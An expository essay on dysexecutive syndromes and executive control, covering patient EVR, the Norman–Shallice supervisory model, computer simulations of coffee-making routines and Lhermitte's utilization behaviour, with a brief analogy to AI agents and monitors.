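# Dysexecutive syndromes as case studies in failed supervision of capable modules

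## Executive control and what frontal damage leaves intact

A person with a dysexecutive syndrome has trouble planning, selecting, inhibiting or checking their behaviour, while their more basic skills remain largely intact. The syndrome usually follows damage to the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, or to regions connected with them. Some people with such damage speak fluently, remember recent events and score well on intelligence tests, yet cannot hold a job or look after their money. Neuropsychologists have called this combination the frontal lobe paradox. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues call it "Mesulam's mystery", after the neurologist Marsel Mesulam, who wrote about it in 1986.

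Much of the modern discussion goes back to EVR, a patient whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. EVR was a successful accountant and comptroller. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large tumour pressing on both his frontal lobes, and the operation damaged both sides of his brain, above the eyes and on the lower part of the inner surface. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, recount what followed. He returned to work after three months, then quit to put his money into a building partnership with a former co-worker who had lost his own job. The venture took all his savings and ended in bankruptcy, according to Schneider and Koenigs (2017) in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. Several later employers dismissed him, generally for lateness and disorganisation. His wife of many years left him, he moved in with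 his parents, and a second marriage soon failed. He spent some entire days shaving and washing his hair. He would not part with six broken fans and five broken television sets. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more.

EVR's test results showed none of these problems. Two years after the operation he had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance IQ of 108 and a memory quotient of 140, on scales where the average is 100. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) gives his IQ as over 130. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which many patients with frontal damage fail. In this test, a person must work out an unstated sorting rule from the examiner's feedback and adapt when the rule changes without warning. EVR completed all six categories in 70 sorts. One evaluator concluded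 that his problems were emotional, with no neurological cause, and that psychotherapy could treat them. Others thought he was malingering.

EVR could even reason well about how people ought to behave. Examiners told him about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that he had resorted to cannibalism to survive. EVR replied that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat the man, not to judge him. Eslinger and Damasio concluded that he still knew normal patterns of social behaviour and could recall them when asked, but that "real life situations failed to evoke them". Damasio (1996) reports the same of similar patients, who retain language, logic and basic attention and can still draw on their social knowledge in the laboratory.

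One explanation is that the examiner does part of the work that the patient can no longer do alone, by setting the goal, explaining the rules and saying when to begin. Newstead and colleagues point out that office tasks come with clear rules and requirements, which everyday life seldom does. Results from less structured tasks partly support this explanation. When researchers sent three patients with frontal damage round a shopping centre with a list of errands, the patients worked inefficiently and broke the rules.

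It is less clear that EVR lost the ability to plan or check. Schneider and Koenigs review considerable evidence that damage like his disrupts the sense of what things are worth. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks, two that make money in the long run and two that lose it. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks, and their skin begins to show a small stress response before they draw from a bad one. Patients with damage in EVR's region keep drawing from the bad decks and show no such response. In another experiment, such patients kept choosing foods they had already eaten their fill of. A study of 344 people linked poor performance on the gambling task most strongly to this region, and poor scores on executive tests to other frontal areas. EVR may therefore have kept the ability to direct his behaviour but lost the values that should have guided it. Either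 loss could explain why his life was badly directed, but the two would need different remedies.

EVR's fame also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Newstead and colleagues screened 20,537 search results and found 28 relevant documents. Only seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000, and many of the recent articles were position papers that cited a handful of old cases or one another. Newstead and colleagues accept that standard tests miss real deficits. Nobody has established how often frontal damage leaves a person as capable on tests as EVR and as helpless outside the clinic.

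### The frontal lobes and Luria's three units

The frontal lobes make up 37 to 39 per cent of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer (Hoffmann, 2013, *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems*). They lie in front of the central sulcus, a groove that runs down each side of the brain. The strip next to the groove, the primary motor cortex, sends commands to the muscles, and the premotor areas just ahead of it help prepare movements. Most of the cortex further forward is prefrontal. The prefrontal cortex has a lateral part on the outer side of the brain, a medial part on the inner surface, where the two hemispheres face each other, and an orbital part on the underside, above the eye sockets.

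Loring and Meador describe the textbook effects of damage to each. Patients with lateral damage have trouble forming hypotheses and keeping to a rule or switching to a new one. Medial damage reduces spontaneous activity, and in severe cases a patient hardly moves, answers in monosyllables and eats only when fed. Orbital damage changes the patient's personality, making them impulsive, irritable and outspoken, and they may begin to copy other people's gestures or use whatever objects are at hand. Actual injuries can span more than one of these regions. The ventromedial region, which EVR's surgery damaged, includes parts of both the medial and the orbital cortex, and Schneider and Koenigs note that it has no clearly defined borders.

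Damage to the supplementary motor area or the corpus callosum can leave a patient with a hand that acts against the patient's wishes. The supplementary motor area, on the medial surface just in front of the primary motor cortex, contributes to movements that a person starts without an outside prompt. The corpus callosum is the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres.

The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria offered an early general account of what the frontal lobes contribute. He held that every mental activity draws on three functional units. The first keeps the brain awake and alert, and *Luria revisited* places it in the brainstem and particularly the thalamus. The second, in the rear part of the cortex, receives, analyses and stores information. *History, citoarchitecture and neurophysiology of human and non human primates' parietal lobe* describes the third, the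 frontal lobes, as the unit that programs, regulates and verifies activity. According to *Executive Dysfunctions in Schizophrenia*, Luria thought that a person solves a problem by analysing the starting conditions, forming a plan, carrying it out and comparing the result with those conditions. On this scheme, a patient with frontal damage but a sound rear cortex could still calculate, speak and recognise objects, yet start on the wrong task or fail to notice that the result has missed its aim.

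### A name for the function

Luria's scheme ties the directing function to a place in the brain. The British psychologist Alan Baddeley came to think that the usual diagnosis of "frontal lobe syndrome" tied the two too closely. He and Barbara Wilson had studied a patient, RJ, who had damage to both frontal lobes. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, recalls that RJ achieved no categories on the card-sorting test and that 43 of his 45 errors were perseverations, meaning that he repeated a response that no longer applied. RJ could name only one animal when asked to list them, yet he readily answered "kangaroo" when asked for an Australian animal that hops. He had the knowledge but could not search his memory for it. He also had dense amnesia and some perceptual difficulties, which limited what Baddeley and Wilson could conclude from his case.

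Baddeley and Wilson proposed "dysexecutive syndrome" as a description of behaviour that did not specify its anatomical basis. Baddeley (1996), in *The fractionation of working memory*, gives two reasons. The frontal lobes are large and almost certainly do other things besides executive control. Executive processes also govern many regions of the brain, so damage outside the frontal lobes might disrupt them. Several journals rejected the paper that made this case, and the referees were evenly split between those who thought the distinction was obvious and those who thought it was obviously wrong. Baddeley and Wilson eventually used the term in the title of their 1988 paper on RJ.

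Frontal damage is the most familiar cause of dysexecutive syndrome, but clinical evidence suggests that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Godefroy (2003), in *Frontal syndrome and disorders of executive functions*, lists strokes in the thalamus and striatum, both deep in the brain, among the causes of executive disorder, along with Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis. Hoffmann adds isolated damage to the brainstem and the cerebellum. The likely reason is that frontal cortex works in circuits that run through deep structures and back again, so a break anywhere in the loop can disturb the whole circuit. Baddeley and his colleagues tested 32 patients with well-established frontal damage and found that only half showed dysexecutive behaviour in daily life, so a scan that shows frontal damage does not establish that the patient has the syndrome. The patients with disturbed behaviour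 were markedly worse at carrying out two tasks at once, but card sorting and word production did not distinguish the two groups.

### Modules and supervisors

A module is a subsystem that can do a specific job, such as grasping a cup or retrieving a memory, without step-by-step direction. A supervisor is any process that directs modules, through monitoring and control. Monitoring means detecting that a module's output does not fit the current goal or the facts. Control means stopping a module or changing which one acts. Luria's verification is a form of monitoring, while his programming and regulation are forms of control. Either can fail without the other. A patient may notice that he is making a mistake but carry on, or may be able to stop but never notice a reason to.

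The obvious objection to positing a supervisor is that it explains behavior by placing a homunculus, or little man, in the head without explaining how the homunculus works. Baddeley accepts the homunculus as a reminder of what needs explaining, provided that theorists go on to explain it. Donald Norman and Tim Shallice made the best-known attempt. In their model, stored routines, or schemas, compete automatically, and a slower system intervenes when that competition would go wrong. Researchers still disagree about whether there is one supervisor or a collection of separate processes.

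The same terms fit AI systems in which one component directs or checks others. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can then answer questions or write code. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly taking actions through tools such as a web browser or a file editor. A coordinating model may divide a job among several agents, or a monitoring program may inspect each action an agent proposes and block the dangerous ones. The coordinator and the monitor are supervisors in the sense above, and the agents are modules.

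### How damage reveals structure

Nobody has a design for the mind that they can read as engineers read the design of a computer system, so much of the case for separate modules and supervisors rests on inference from injury. The basic observation is a dissociation, which Bell and Halligan (2009) define as damage that affects one process and spares another. One dissociation is weak evidence, because the failed task may be harder and would therefore be the first to show any general loss of capacity. A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patients, and Bell and Halligan report that researchers take such a pair as evidence of two functionally independent processes.

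People with classic amnesia form almost no lasting new memories, but Baddeley and Elizabeth Warrington found that over intervals of seconds they forgot no faster than anyone else. Shallice and Warrington then described patients with left-hemisphere damage who could repeat back only about two digits but whose long-term memory was apparently normal. These patients helped separate two kinds of memory, and they also contradicted the leading theory of the time, which held that information passed through the short-term store to reach the long-term one and that the short-term store was the workspace for thinking in general. If that were right, patients with a two-digit span should have been severely disabled, but one was a very efficient secretary and another ran a shop and looked after a family.

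Studies of frontal damage have also found double dissociations. *Brenda Milner*, an account of the neuropsychologist's work, describes patients with left frontal damage who produced few words on a fluency test but recalled verbal material normally. Patients with left temporal damage had normal fluency but poor recall.

Neuropsychologists often study a single person at length, because no two injuries are alike and averaging over many patients can blur patterns of this kind. PV, an Italian woman with a highly selective loss of short-term verbal memory, learned pairs of familiar Italian words at a normal rate. But when she was given eight Russian words to learn with their Italian meanings, she had learned none by the time every comparison subject knew all eight. Baddeley and his colleagues inferred that short-term verbal memory helps people learn the sounds of new words. They had no second patient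 to test, so they looked for the same effect in healthy volunteers, who were worse at learning Finnish vocabulary when they had to keep repeating an irrelevant sound.

All these inferences assume that the damaged system is the old one minus a part. The case of K.M. suggests that this assumption doesn't always hold. A skull fracture at 16 injured both his frontal lobes and left him with severe epilepsy. He became violent and stubborn, and would set out to post a letter and forget to do it. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of his frontal lobes. K.M. became pleasant and considerate, rather than getting worse as the assumption would predict. He later enlisted in the army and managed his money without much trouble. His IQ score rose from 83 to 94, although practice and a different version of the test may account for the gain. Loring and Meador conclude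 that diseased tissue can interfere with healthy tissue and do more harm than missing tissue. Some symptoms may therefore come from faulty signals that the diseased tissue still sends to the rest of the brain.

The age at which damage occurs also matters. Loring and Meador describe two people with frontal injuries from before the age of 16 months. As adults they stole, assaulted or abused others and could not keep a job. Unlike EVR, they could not give the right answers to questions about social conduct, presumably because they had never learned them. EVR had 35 years with a working brain in which to learn them. Dysfunction can also extend beyond the visible injury. *Metabolic lesion-deficit mapping of human cognition*, which related test scores to the brain's metabolic activity, found larger and more scattered critical regions than maps of structural damage had shown.

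Observers sometimes miss the effects of frontal damage. Phineas Gage, the American railway foreman who survived an iron bar through his skull in 1848, is now the standard example of a personality altered by such damage, but for about twenty years physicians cited him for the opposite conclusion. Henry Bigelow of Harvard had examined him and pronounced him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind", and 11 of the 14 references to Gage in American medical journals before 1868 followed Bigelow. Gage's own doctor, John Harlow, did not report until 1868 that Gage's employers had found him so changed that they would not give him his job back.

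## The Norman–Shallice model of routine action and supervision

Donald Norman and Tim Shallice came to their model from different problems. Norman, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, studied slips, in which a competent person does something they did not mean to do. Baddeley's example is setting off for the supermarket on a Saturday morning and ending up at the office, and he adds that a similar lapse could cause an air crash or a nuclear accident. Shallice, a neuropsychologist then in Cambridge, wanted to understand what the frontal lobes do and why some patients with frontal damage behave strangely. In both the slips and the patients' behaviour, an intact skill runs at the wrong time.

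Slips are common in healthy people. Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, cite a study by the psychologist James Reason in which 35 volunteers kept a diary of actions that did not go as planned and reported just under one slip each per day. One man in Reason's examples meant to fetch his car for the drive to work but, once in the garage, dressed for gardening instead. In 1890, William James described a person who went to the bedroom to change for dinner and ended up undressed and ready for bed. Both people carried out an orderly routine that suited the place they were in. Reason also found that people tend to be highly distracted when they slip, with a median rating of 6 on a seven-point scale.

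### How the model selects an action

In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed that most actions need no deliberate attention. A person has a large store of schemas for actions and thoughts, most of them dormant at any moment. A schema takes control of behaviour when its activation passes a threshold.

A schema's activation comes partly from higher-level schemas. When someone starts to drive, the schema for driving activates the schemas for steering, braking and overtaking, and these in turn activate smaller ones such as changing gear. The rest comes mainly from the surroundings. Each schema has trigger conditions, which specify when it should run, and the better the current situation matches them, the more activation the schema receives. For example, brake lights on the car ahead closely match the trigger conditions for braking.

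Several schemas are usually active at once, and some cannot run together. A typist writing "very" needs the left index finger for both the "v" and the "r", but the right hand can move towards the "y" while the left is still busy. In the model, active schemas inhibit one another, particularly when they need the same finger, limb or mental resource. This inhibition exaggerates small differences in activation until one schema passes the threshold and runs. Norman and Shallice call this process contention scheduling. Once a schema is running, it continues until it reaches its goal, something actively switches it off, or it lacks something it needs.

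The supervisor is the supervisory attentional system, which Norman and Shallice linked to the prefrontal cortex. It monitors activity as a whole and influences action only indirectly, by adding activation to some schemas or taking it away from others. When this influence stops, a schema's activation returns to its normal value, which is why a resolution can fail within seconds. One of the two authors had decided not to take another bite of a rich dessert, but after a brief lapse of attention found that he had eaten it. A strong trigger can also outweigh the supervisor's influence while it is still being applied. People who are trying to ignore a stream of words still tend to notice their own name because it is such a strong trigger.

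Norman and Shallice list five kinds of situation in which triggers and competition alone are likely to select the wrong schema:

- planning or making a decision;
- correcting something that has gone wrong;
- carrying out a new or poorly learned sequence of actions;
- doing something dangerous or technically difficult;
- overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation.

Supervision is slow and can support only a little at a time. A beginner has only fragments of a schema for a new skill, and the supervisor has to support each fragment in turn. Supervising a well-practised skill can make performance worse, because the extra activation masks the fine cues that normally time each movement.

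Experiments on divided attention gave the model some early support. If attention matters mainly for selecting actions, a second task should interfere most when a movement begins or ends. Researchers had found that people respond more slowly to a signal at the start or end of a movement than to one in the middle. In another experiment, pianists played while doing a second task, and performance suffered for all but the most competent one. The others had to recover from passages that were technically hard for them. But Norman and Shallice developed the model with such results in mind, so the results were not independent tests of it.

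The model specifies how the supervisor influences schemas, but not how it detects that the wrong schema is winning or works out which one to support. Baddeley adopted the supervisory system as the "central executive" in his theory of working memory because rival theories of attention dealt mostly with perception and little with action. He accepts that the system might be another homunculus. His remedy was to list its jobs and study them separately, which led to the question of whether it is one system or several.

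### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An examiner has just asked a patient a question, and a comb is lying on the table between them. Two schemas are active: "comb hair", with a trigger strength of 0.6, and "answer the examiner", with a trigger strength of 0.4. Each schema loses activation equal to half the activation of the other, and a schema must pass 0.5 to run. Let *C* be the activation of combing, *A* the activation of answering, and *b* the bias that the supervisor adds to answering. The two schemas settle at the values that satisfy both of these equations:

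*C* = 0.6 − 0.5*A*

*A* = 0.4 + *b* − 0.5*C*

With a bias of 0.4, answering settles at about 0.67 and combing at about 0.27, so the patient answers. Without the bias, the patient combs instead. In the last row of the table, the supervisor is still missing, but the examiner's question is so absorbing that the trigger for answering rises to 0.8.

| Situation | Trigger for answering | Bias on answering | Combing settles at | Answering settles at | What the patient does |
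|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor working | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.67 | Answers |
| Supervisor lost | 0.4 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.13 | Combs |
| Supervisor lost, absorbing question | 0.8 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.67 | Answers |

The first and last rows end with the same result because only the sum of trigger and bias enters the second equation. A strong external cue can therefore fully replace a missing internal bias, and an examiner who watched only the final behaviour could not tell the two patients apart. This may partly explain why people such as EVR do well in the clinic, where the examiner's instructions strengthen the trigger for the right response. To expose the deficit, an examiner would have to weaken the cue for the right action or strengthen the cue for a wrong one.

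### Opposite symptoms from one loss

Patients with frontal damage often perseverate, as RJ did in card sorting, but they are also often distractible, moving from one thing to another. Norman and Shallice argued that these seemingly opposite faults both follow from the loss of the supervisor, and that the strength of the competing schemas determines which one appears.

Suppose a patient has been sorting cards by colour when the examiner, without warning, starts rewarding sorting by shape. Long use has given the colour schema an input of 0.9, while the shape schema has 0.5. With the same inhibition as before, their activations settle at 0.87 and 0.07. Small changes in the surroundings make no difference, and the patient keeps sorting by colour. Only a large bias towards shape could reverse the result, and it would have to come from the supervisor.

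Suppose the inputs are nearly equal, at 0.8 and 0.75. The schemas settle at 0.57 and 0.47, so the first one runs. If a noise or a glance across the room swaps the two inputs, the second schema runs instead. A patient without a supervisor will switch every time the stronger input changes. A bias of 0.2 towards the first schema would keep it ahead in both cases.

Norman and Shallice cite evidence for both patterns. Patients with frontal damage tend to keep to the old rule in card sorting even after the examiner tells them they are wrong. One study found that they were the most impaired group on the Stroop test, in which people must hold back a habitual response, typically by naming a word's ink colour when the word spells a different colour. Clinicians had also described unstable attention in these patients, and animals with prefrontal damage show both patterns.

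Explaining perseveration and distractibility by a single loss keeps the model simple but makes it harder to refute. After the event, anyone can account for perseveration by assuming that one schema was much stronger than the others, or for distractibility by assuming that several were about equally strong. The explanation is testable only if a researcher controls the strength of the triggers in advance, for example by varying how much a person has practised the old rule.

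### The Tower of London

Planning comes first on Norman and Shallice's list, and Shallice (1982), in *Specific impairments of planning*, devised a test of it. In the Tower of London, three coloured beads sit on three pegs of different heights, which can hold one, two and three beads. The examiner shows a target arrangement, and the person must reach it in a fixed number of moves, moving one bead at a time. In the harder problems, the obvious move is wrong, and a bead already in its final position may have to move away so that another can get past. The person must therefore hold back a move prompted by the sight of the pegs, and has no stored routine to use instead.

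Shallice found that patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did worse on the Tower of London than patients with damage elsewhere. This fitted the model and an earlier Soviet observation that frontal patients tend to start work on a problem without first assessing it. Unterrainer and Owen, in a review of planning research, describe the test as well established and widely used.

The cause of a poor score is unclear because the puzzle also requires a person to remember intermediate positions and keep track of the rules. Damage outside the frontal lobes can also affect performance. Adrian Owen and colleagues found in 1992 that patients taking medication for Parkinson's disease, which affects circuits deep in the brain, were slow to make their first move but not significantly slower than other people after that. A planning deficit could explain the delay, since most of the planning should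 happen before the first move, but Cooper and Shallice propose that contention scheduling itself is slow to select a schema.

### Making coffee by computer

For twenty years the model existed only in words, so nobody could check whether schemas that competed in this way would produce orderly behaviour. The neuropsychologist Myrna Schwartz and her colleagues had also objected to Shallice's claim that slips result from a loss of supervision. Slips mostly happen during routine tasks, which, according to the model, contention scheduling handles without supervision.

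Schwartz's team had filmed a patient, HH, at 28 hospital breakfasts. He had damage to the inner surface of both frontal lobes, mostly on the right. While making coffee he put oatmeal into the mug nine times, and butter, salt and orange juice twice each, although he could recognise them all. At first about 80 per cent of his actions contributed nothing to the step he was on, falling to about 20 per cent as he recovered. Schwartz and her colleagues argued that the higher levels of the task had weaker control over the lower ones.

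Cooper and Shallice turned contention scheduling into a computer program and gave it HH's task. The simulated tray held 13 objects, including a coffee packet, a sugar bowl, a milk carton, a salt packet and a glass of juice. The program had 22 schemas arranged in levels, with "prepare instant coffee" at the top, "add sugar from bowl" lower down, and single actions such as "pick up" and "pour" at the bottom. Objects also had activations, which determined the object an action would use.

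Each schema's activation lies between 0 and 1, rests at 0.1 and must pass 0.6 for the schema to run. On every cycle of the program, four influences act on it:

- support from the schema above it, if that schema is running;
- support from relevant objects on the tray;
- support from its own activation, which turns into inhibition once the schema has achieved all its subgoals;
- inhibition from its competitors, in proportion to how far each is above its resting level.

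The program takes a weighted sum of these, adds a little random noise, and updates the activation by this rule:

new activation = *f*(0.8 × *f*⁻¹(current activation) + net input)

Here *f* is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and *f*(0) = 0.1. The inverse, *f*⁻¹, recovers the schema's accumulated input, 80 per cent of which carries over to the next cycle. Activation therefore rises and falls smoothly, and a schema that loses all support fades back to its resting level.

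With suitable settings the program made coffee without errors. In a typical run it took 12 actions over 397 cycles to add coffee from the packet, sugar from the bowl and milk from the carton. Cooper and Shallice then imitated brain damage by changing how much weight the program gave to support from higher schemas relative to support from objects. The weight ranged from 0, where only the objects counted, to 1, where only the higher schemas did. They ran the task 50 times at each of 101 weights.

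Between about 0.75 and 0.95, the program made no errors. Between 0.65 and 0.75, it typically used one wrong object throughout a step, for example by picking up the sugar packet when it should have added milk. At lower values, it left out some steps and repeated others. Below 0.35, it mostly picked up one object and put it down again repeatedly, which Cooper and Shallice compare to the behaviour of patients who use whatever is in front of them. The decline was uneven, as the program usually completed at least one part of the task between 0.35 and 0.50 but not near 0.57.

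Other changes produced other slips. When schemas supported themselves too strongly, the program drank from the sugar bowl before the coffee was ready, or emptied the same sugar packet into the mug twice. When both higher schemas and objects had too little influence, it opened the milk carton and put it down without pouring. Extra noise, combined with weaker links from schemas to objects, made it pour the cereal bowl into the mug.

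Weakening the schemas' support for themselves, within limits, delayed the program's start to 1,439 cycles, compared with 113 at a higher setting, but made the rest of the task only slightly longer. This delay resembles the trouble people with Parkinson's disease have starting a movement. Several schemas are about equally active at the start of the task, and a weakened competition takes a long time to separate them. The delay disappeared when the program had to add the coffee first, because fewer schemas were then competing. Cooper and Shallice predict that patients, too, should start faster when the task leaves them little choice.

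The program matched HH only partly. His mixture of useful and useless actions looked most like the program's at settings between 0.60 and 0.62, which supports the idea that he had lost top-down control. But HH's most striking mistake was to use the wrong object, and the program rarely did so when Cooper and Shallice changed only this balance. They suggest that HH may have had a second deficit, in the links between schemas and objects, or that the rest of his breakfast interfered. Either is possible, but each extra deficit makes the model easier to fit to a patient, so a good fit is less impressive. Some patients also repeat a finished step after doing something else in between, which the program never did.

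The simulation does not test the supervisor, because Cooper and Shallice did not build one. The program recorded which subgoals it had completed, but it could not detect or correct errors. They left that to a future model of the supervisory system. They damaged the flow of activation from one schema to another within the routine system. The results therefore support Schwartz's view that damage within the routine system can itself disrupt routine action, as well as Shallice's view that competition between schemas can produce orderly action.

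### A network without schemas

The psychologists Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut doubted that the brain needs explicit schemas to carry out a routine. Their 2004 paper, *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, presented a neural network that learned to make coffee without them. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In this network, one set of units represented the object the system was looking at and the object it was holding. Another set represented the next action, such as pouring, stirring or looking at something else. Between them lay a layer of hidden units that were also connected to one another. Through these recurrent connections, the hidden layer's state at one step influenced its state at the next, so the network could keep track of what it had already done.

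Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on four versions of a coffee-making sequence, one of which had 37 steps. Sugar came before cream in some versions and after it in others. They also trained it on a tea-making task that shared the steps for adding sugar, and on 267 single-step examples of plausible actions with the objects. At each step the network produced a next action, and training adjusted the connections whenever this differed from the correct one. The trained network stores the routine for adding sugar across the same connections as everything else it learned, with no separate element that represents "add sugar".

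Botvinick and Plaut simulated distraction by adding a little random noise to the signals in the network's recurrent connections, and brain damage by adding more. The noise corrupted the network's record of where it was in the task, and the resulting errors resembled both the slips of healthy people and those of patients. This account was simpler than Cooper and Shallice's, which needed several different changes to produce its range of errors.

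Botvinick and Plaut also raised objections to schema hierarchies in general. One is that a learner has to know where a sequence begins and ends to form a schema for it, but people often find those boundaries only once they know the sequence. They also objected to how Cooper and Shallice's program put steps in order. It withheld support from a step until the necessary earlier steps were complete, but Cooper and Shallice did not explain what mechanism in the brain could do this, so the model assumed part of what it was supposed to explain.

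Their third objection is that everyday routines vary with context. A waiter might have three regular customers, one who takes no sugar in coffee, one who takes one spoonful and one who takes two. A single schema for adding sugar cannot specify the right amount for each customer, and separate schemas would not capture how similar the three actions are. A network that stores all the versions in the same connections can use what they have in common and still keep them distinct.

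The network also predicted that an interruption in the middle of a step would cause more mistakes at the next decision than an interruption at the end of the step. This is surprising, because the end of a step is when a person has to decide what to do next. But halfway through adding sugar, the next movement is the same for tea and coffee, so the network's record of which drink it is making is faint and easy to corrupt. Botvinick and Bylsma confirmed the prediction by having people make coffee repeatedly and interrupting them often. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance to known errors, because the prediction came before the data.

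Cooper and Shallice (2006) replied with further arguments and simulations in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*. They held that schemas and goals are real causes of behaviour, and that a model without them cannot account for how flexibly people act. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) answered in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*. They called the critique careful and constructive but argued that it mistook superficial details of their program for fundamental claims of their theory.

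Other researchers also addressed flexibility. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* identifies two main weaknesses in the network: an implausible method of learning and an inability to explain how people direct their behaviour towards goals. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to changed circumstances, and in which their choices depended on more than how often actions had occurred together. These findings are a problem for any account in which a routine consists only of learned associations between steps, but they do not show that the brain contains schemas of the kind that Cooper and Shallice programmed.

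### What the dispute means for a separate supervisor

Both sides modelled routine behaviour and neither built a working supervisor, so their dispute cannot settle whether one exists. It does weaken one argument for a supervisor. If noise inside a routine system can produce slips and disorganised actions, a patient who makes such errors need not have a damaged supervisor. HH's oatmeal coffee is therefore poor evidence that a supervisor exists. Better evidence would come from the five kinds of situation on Norman and Shallice's list, in which a person has no suitable routine or has to hold back a strong one. The Tower of London presents such a situation, but Botvinick and Plaut's network was not designed for it.

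Shallice and Cipolotti keep the division into two levels in a later review, *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*. They describe a supervisory system in the prefrontal cortex that boosts the relevant schemas when contention scheduling cannot cope, and they interpret patients' unprompted use of objects as contention scheduling operating alone.

If Botvinick and Plaut are right about routines, however, a supervisor would have to work differently. Norman and Shallice's supervisor raises or lowers the activation of a particular schema, but a network with no schema for adding sugar has no such activation to change. The supervisor would have to supply an extra input that shifts the state of the whole network. Botvinick and Plaut did something similar in some simulations, switching on a unit meaning "make coffee" at the first step and then leaving the network to continue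 alone. Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009) combined the two approaches in *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*. They noted that earlier models either could not learn or had no connection to deliberate control, and they presented a recurrent network intended to overcome both limitations.

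## Utilization behaviour: objects that trigger their own use

In utilization behaviour, a patient uses objects because they are present, without being asked or needing to. Faced with a jug of water and a glass, for example, the patient pours some water and drinks it. The French neurologist François Lhermitte named the sign in 1983. The leading explanation is that the patient has lost the supervisor in the Norman–Shallice model, but researchers still disagree about how common the sign is, which damage causes it and whether it is a failure of control at all.

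*Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) explains how clinicians can distinguish utilization behaviour from several similar signs. In the grasp reflex, which is normal in infants and can return after brain damage, the hand closes on whatever touches the palm, and some patients cannot let go. In manual groping, an object seems to draw the hand towards it, and the movements are repetitive and purposeless. A patient with utilization behaviour carries out whole actions in the right order, such as measuring a wall, fetching a hammer and hanging a picture. HH, who put oatmeal in his coffee, had a different problem, because he could not get through a routine correctly. Cooper and Shallice's simulation also matches utilization behaviour poorly, since it repeatedly picks up and puts down one object, which is more like fidgeting than hanging a picture.

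Ordinary compliance is harder to rule out. A patient who thinks the examiner wants him to use the objects has misunderstood the situation, but he may still be in full control of his actions.

### Lhermitte's patients

Jarry, Le Gall and colleagues (2017), in *Les phénomènes de dépendance à l’environnement*, describe Lhermitte's procedure. The examiner first tested for the grasp reflex. He then showed the patient everyday objects, such as a jug and a glass or a box of matches and a candle, and placed them in the patient's hands. He gave no instructions and answered no questions. Patients used the objects correctly and often without apparent haste or compulsion. If matches fell out of the box, a patient might put them back before lighting one. Some patients hesitated and asked what the examiner wanted before deciding what to do. Some refused particular objects; one man, for example, was unwilling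 to use a make-up kit. Lhermitte took these refusals as evidence that the patients were making decisions and that the behaviour was not a reflex.

The examiner then told the patient not to use the objects and repeated the test. Most patients could recall this instruction, but they used the objects anyway. Lhermitte also tested nearly 100 people without brain damage, and none of them used the objects. Most did not ask what to do, and afterwards they guessed that he had been testing the sensitivity of their palms.

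Lhermitte described imitation behaviour, a related sign in which patients copy the examiner without being told to. When he gave a military salute, made the sign of the cross or remarked that he preferred winter to summer, patients copied him, and most continued after he told them to stop. Of more than 200 people without the disorder, aged from two to over 80, none did the same. The adults among them said later that they had thought they were dealing with a madman or a clown.

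In 1986 Lhermitte grouped the two signs under the name "environmental dependency syndrome", which he called a disorder of personal autonomy. He described two patients whose behaviour depended on a whole setting. When he told them his home was a museum, they inspected the furniture and commented on each picture. Iaccarino and colleagues recount similar cases from other clinics. When doctors brought a former teacher with damage to both frontal lobes into a lecture room with a board and pens, he treated the doctors as his pupils. A 65-year-old politician and amateur actor, whose brain had lost oxygen during a cardiac arrest, took on whatever social role his surroundings suggested.

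These cases fit the idea of a trigger less well. People have years of habit in pouring from a jug into a glass, but no similar habit of acting like a museum visitor in a private home. The two patients were responding to what Lhermitte had told them, and a polite guest might have played along too.

### Induced and incidental use

Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989), in *The origins of utilisation behaviour*, suspected that Lhermitte's procedure might invite the behaviour he was looking for, because people usually hand someone an object when they want that person to do something with it. They left objects on the desk while their patient worked on other tasks, and did not draw his attention to them. The patient, who had damage to the lower inner surface of both frontal lobes, still picked up the objects and used them. Shallice and colleagues called this incidental utilization, to distinguish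 it from induced utilization, which appears only with Lhermitte's procedure.

They also graded what the patient did. Toying means handling an object without using it for anything, such as picking up a pen. Coherent activity means using objects together for their normal purpose, such as writing on paper with the pen. Complex toying falls between the two. The grades matter because healthy people toy with objects too. Chapados Noreau (2014), in *Frontal cortical lesions and their effect on the control of memory retrieval*, set six groups of objects in front of people for 30 seconds each. Eight of 20 healthy volunteers toyed with at least one object, compared with 13 of 20 patients with frontal damage, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of those who toyed only once did so with a pen and paper, which people might reasonably expect to need in a psychological test.

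Shallice's patient used the objects most often in the short gaps between tasks, and more during tasks that involved listening and speaking than during tasks that involved looking and moving. The model can explain both patterns. In a gap, no task schema is running that could inhibit the schemas for using the objects. A spoken task leaves the hands free, so it competes with those schemas less than a manual task does. But a patient who wrongly believed that he was supposed to use the objects would also use them when his hands were free, so the patterns do not rule out a misunderstanding. Stronger evidence for the model is that nobody had mentioned the objects or handed them to him.

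### Why the rates differ

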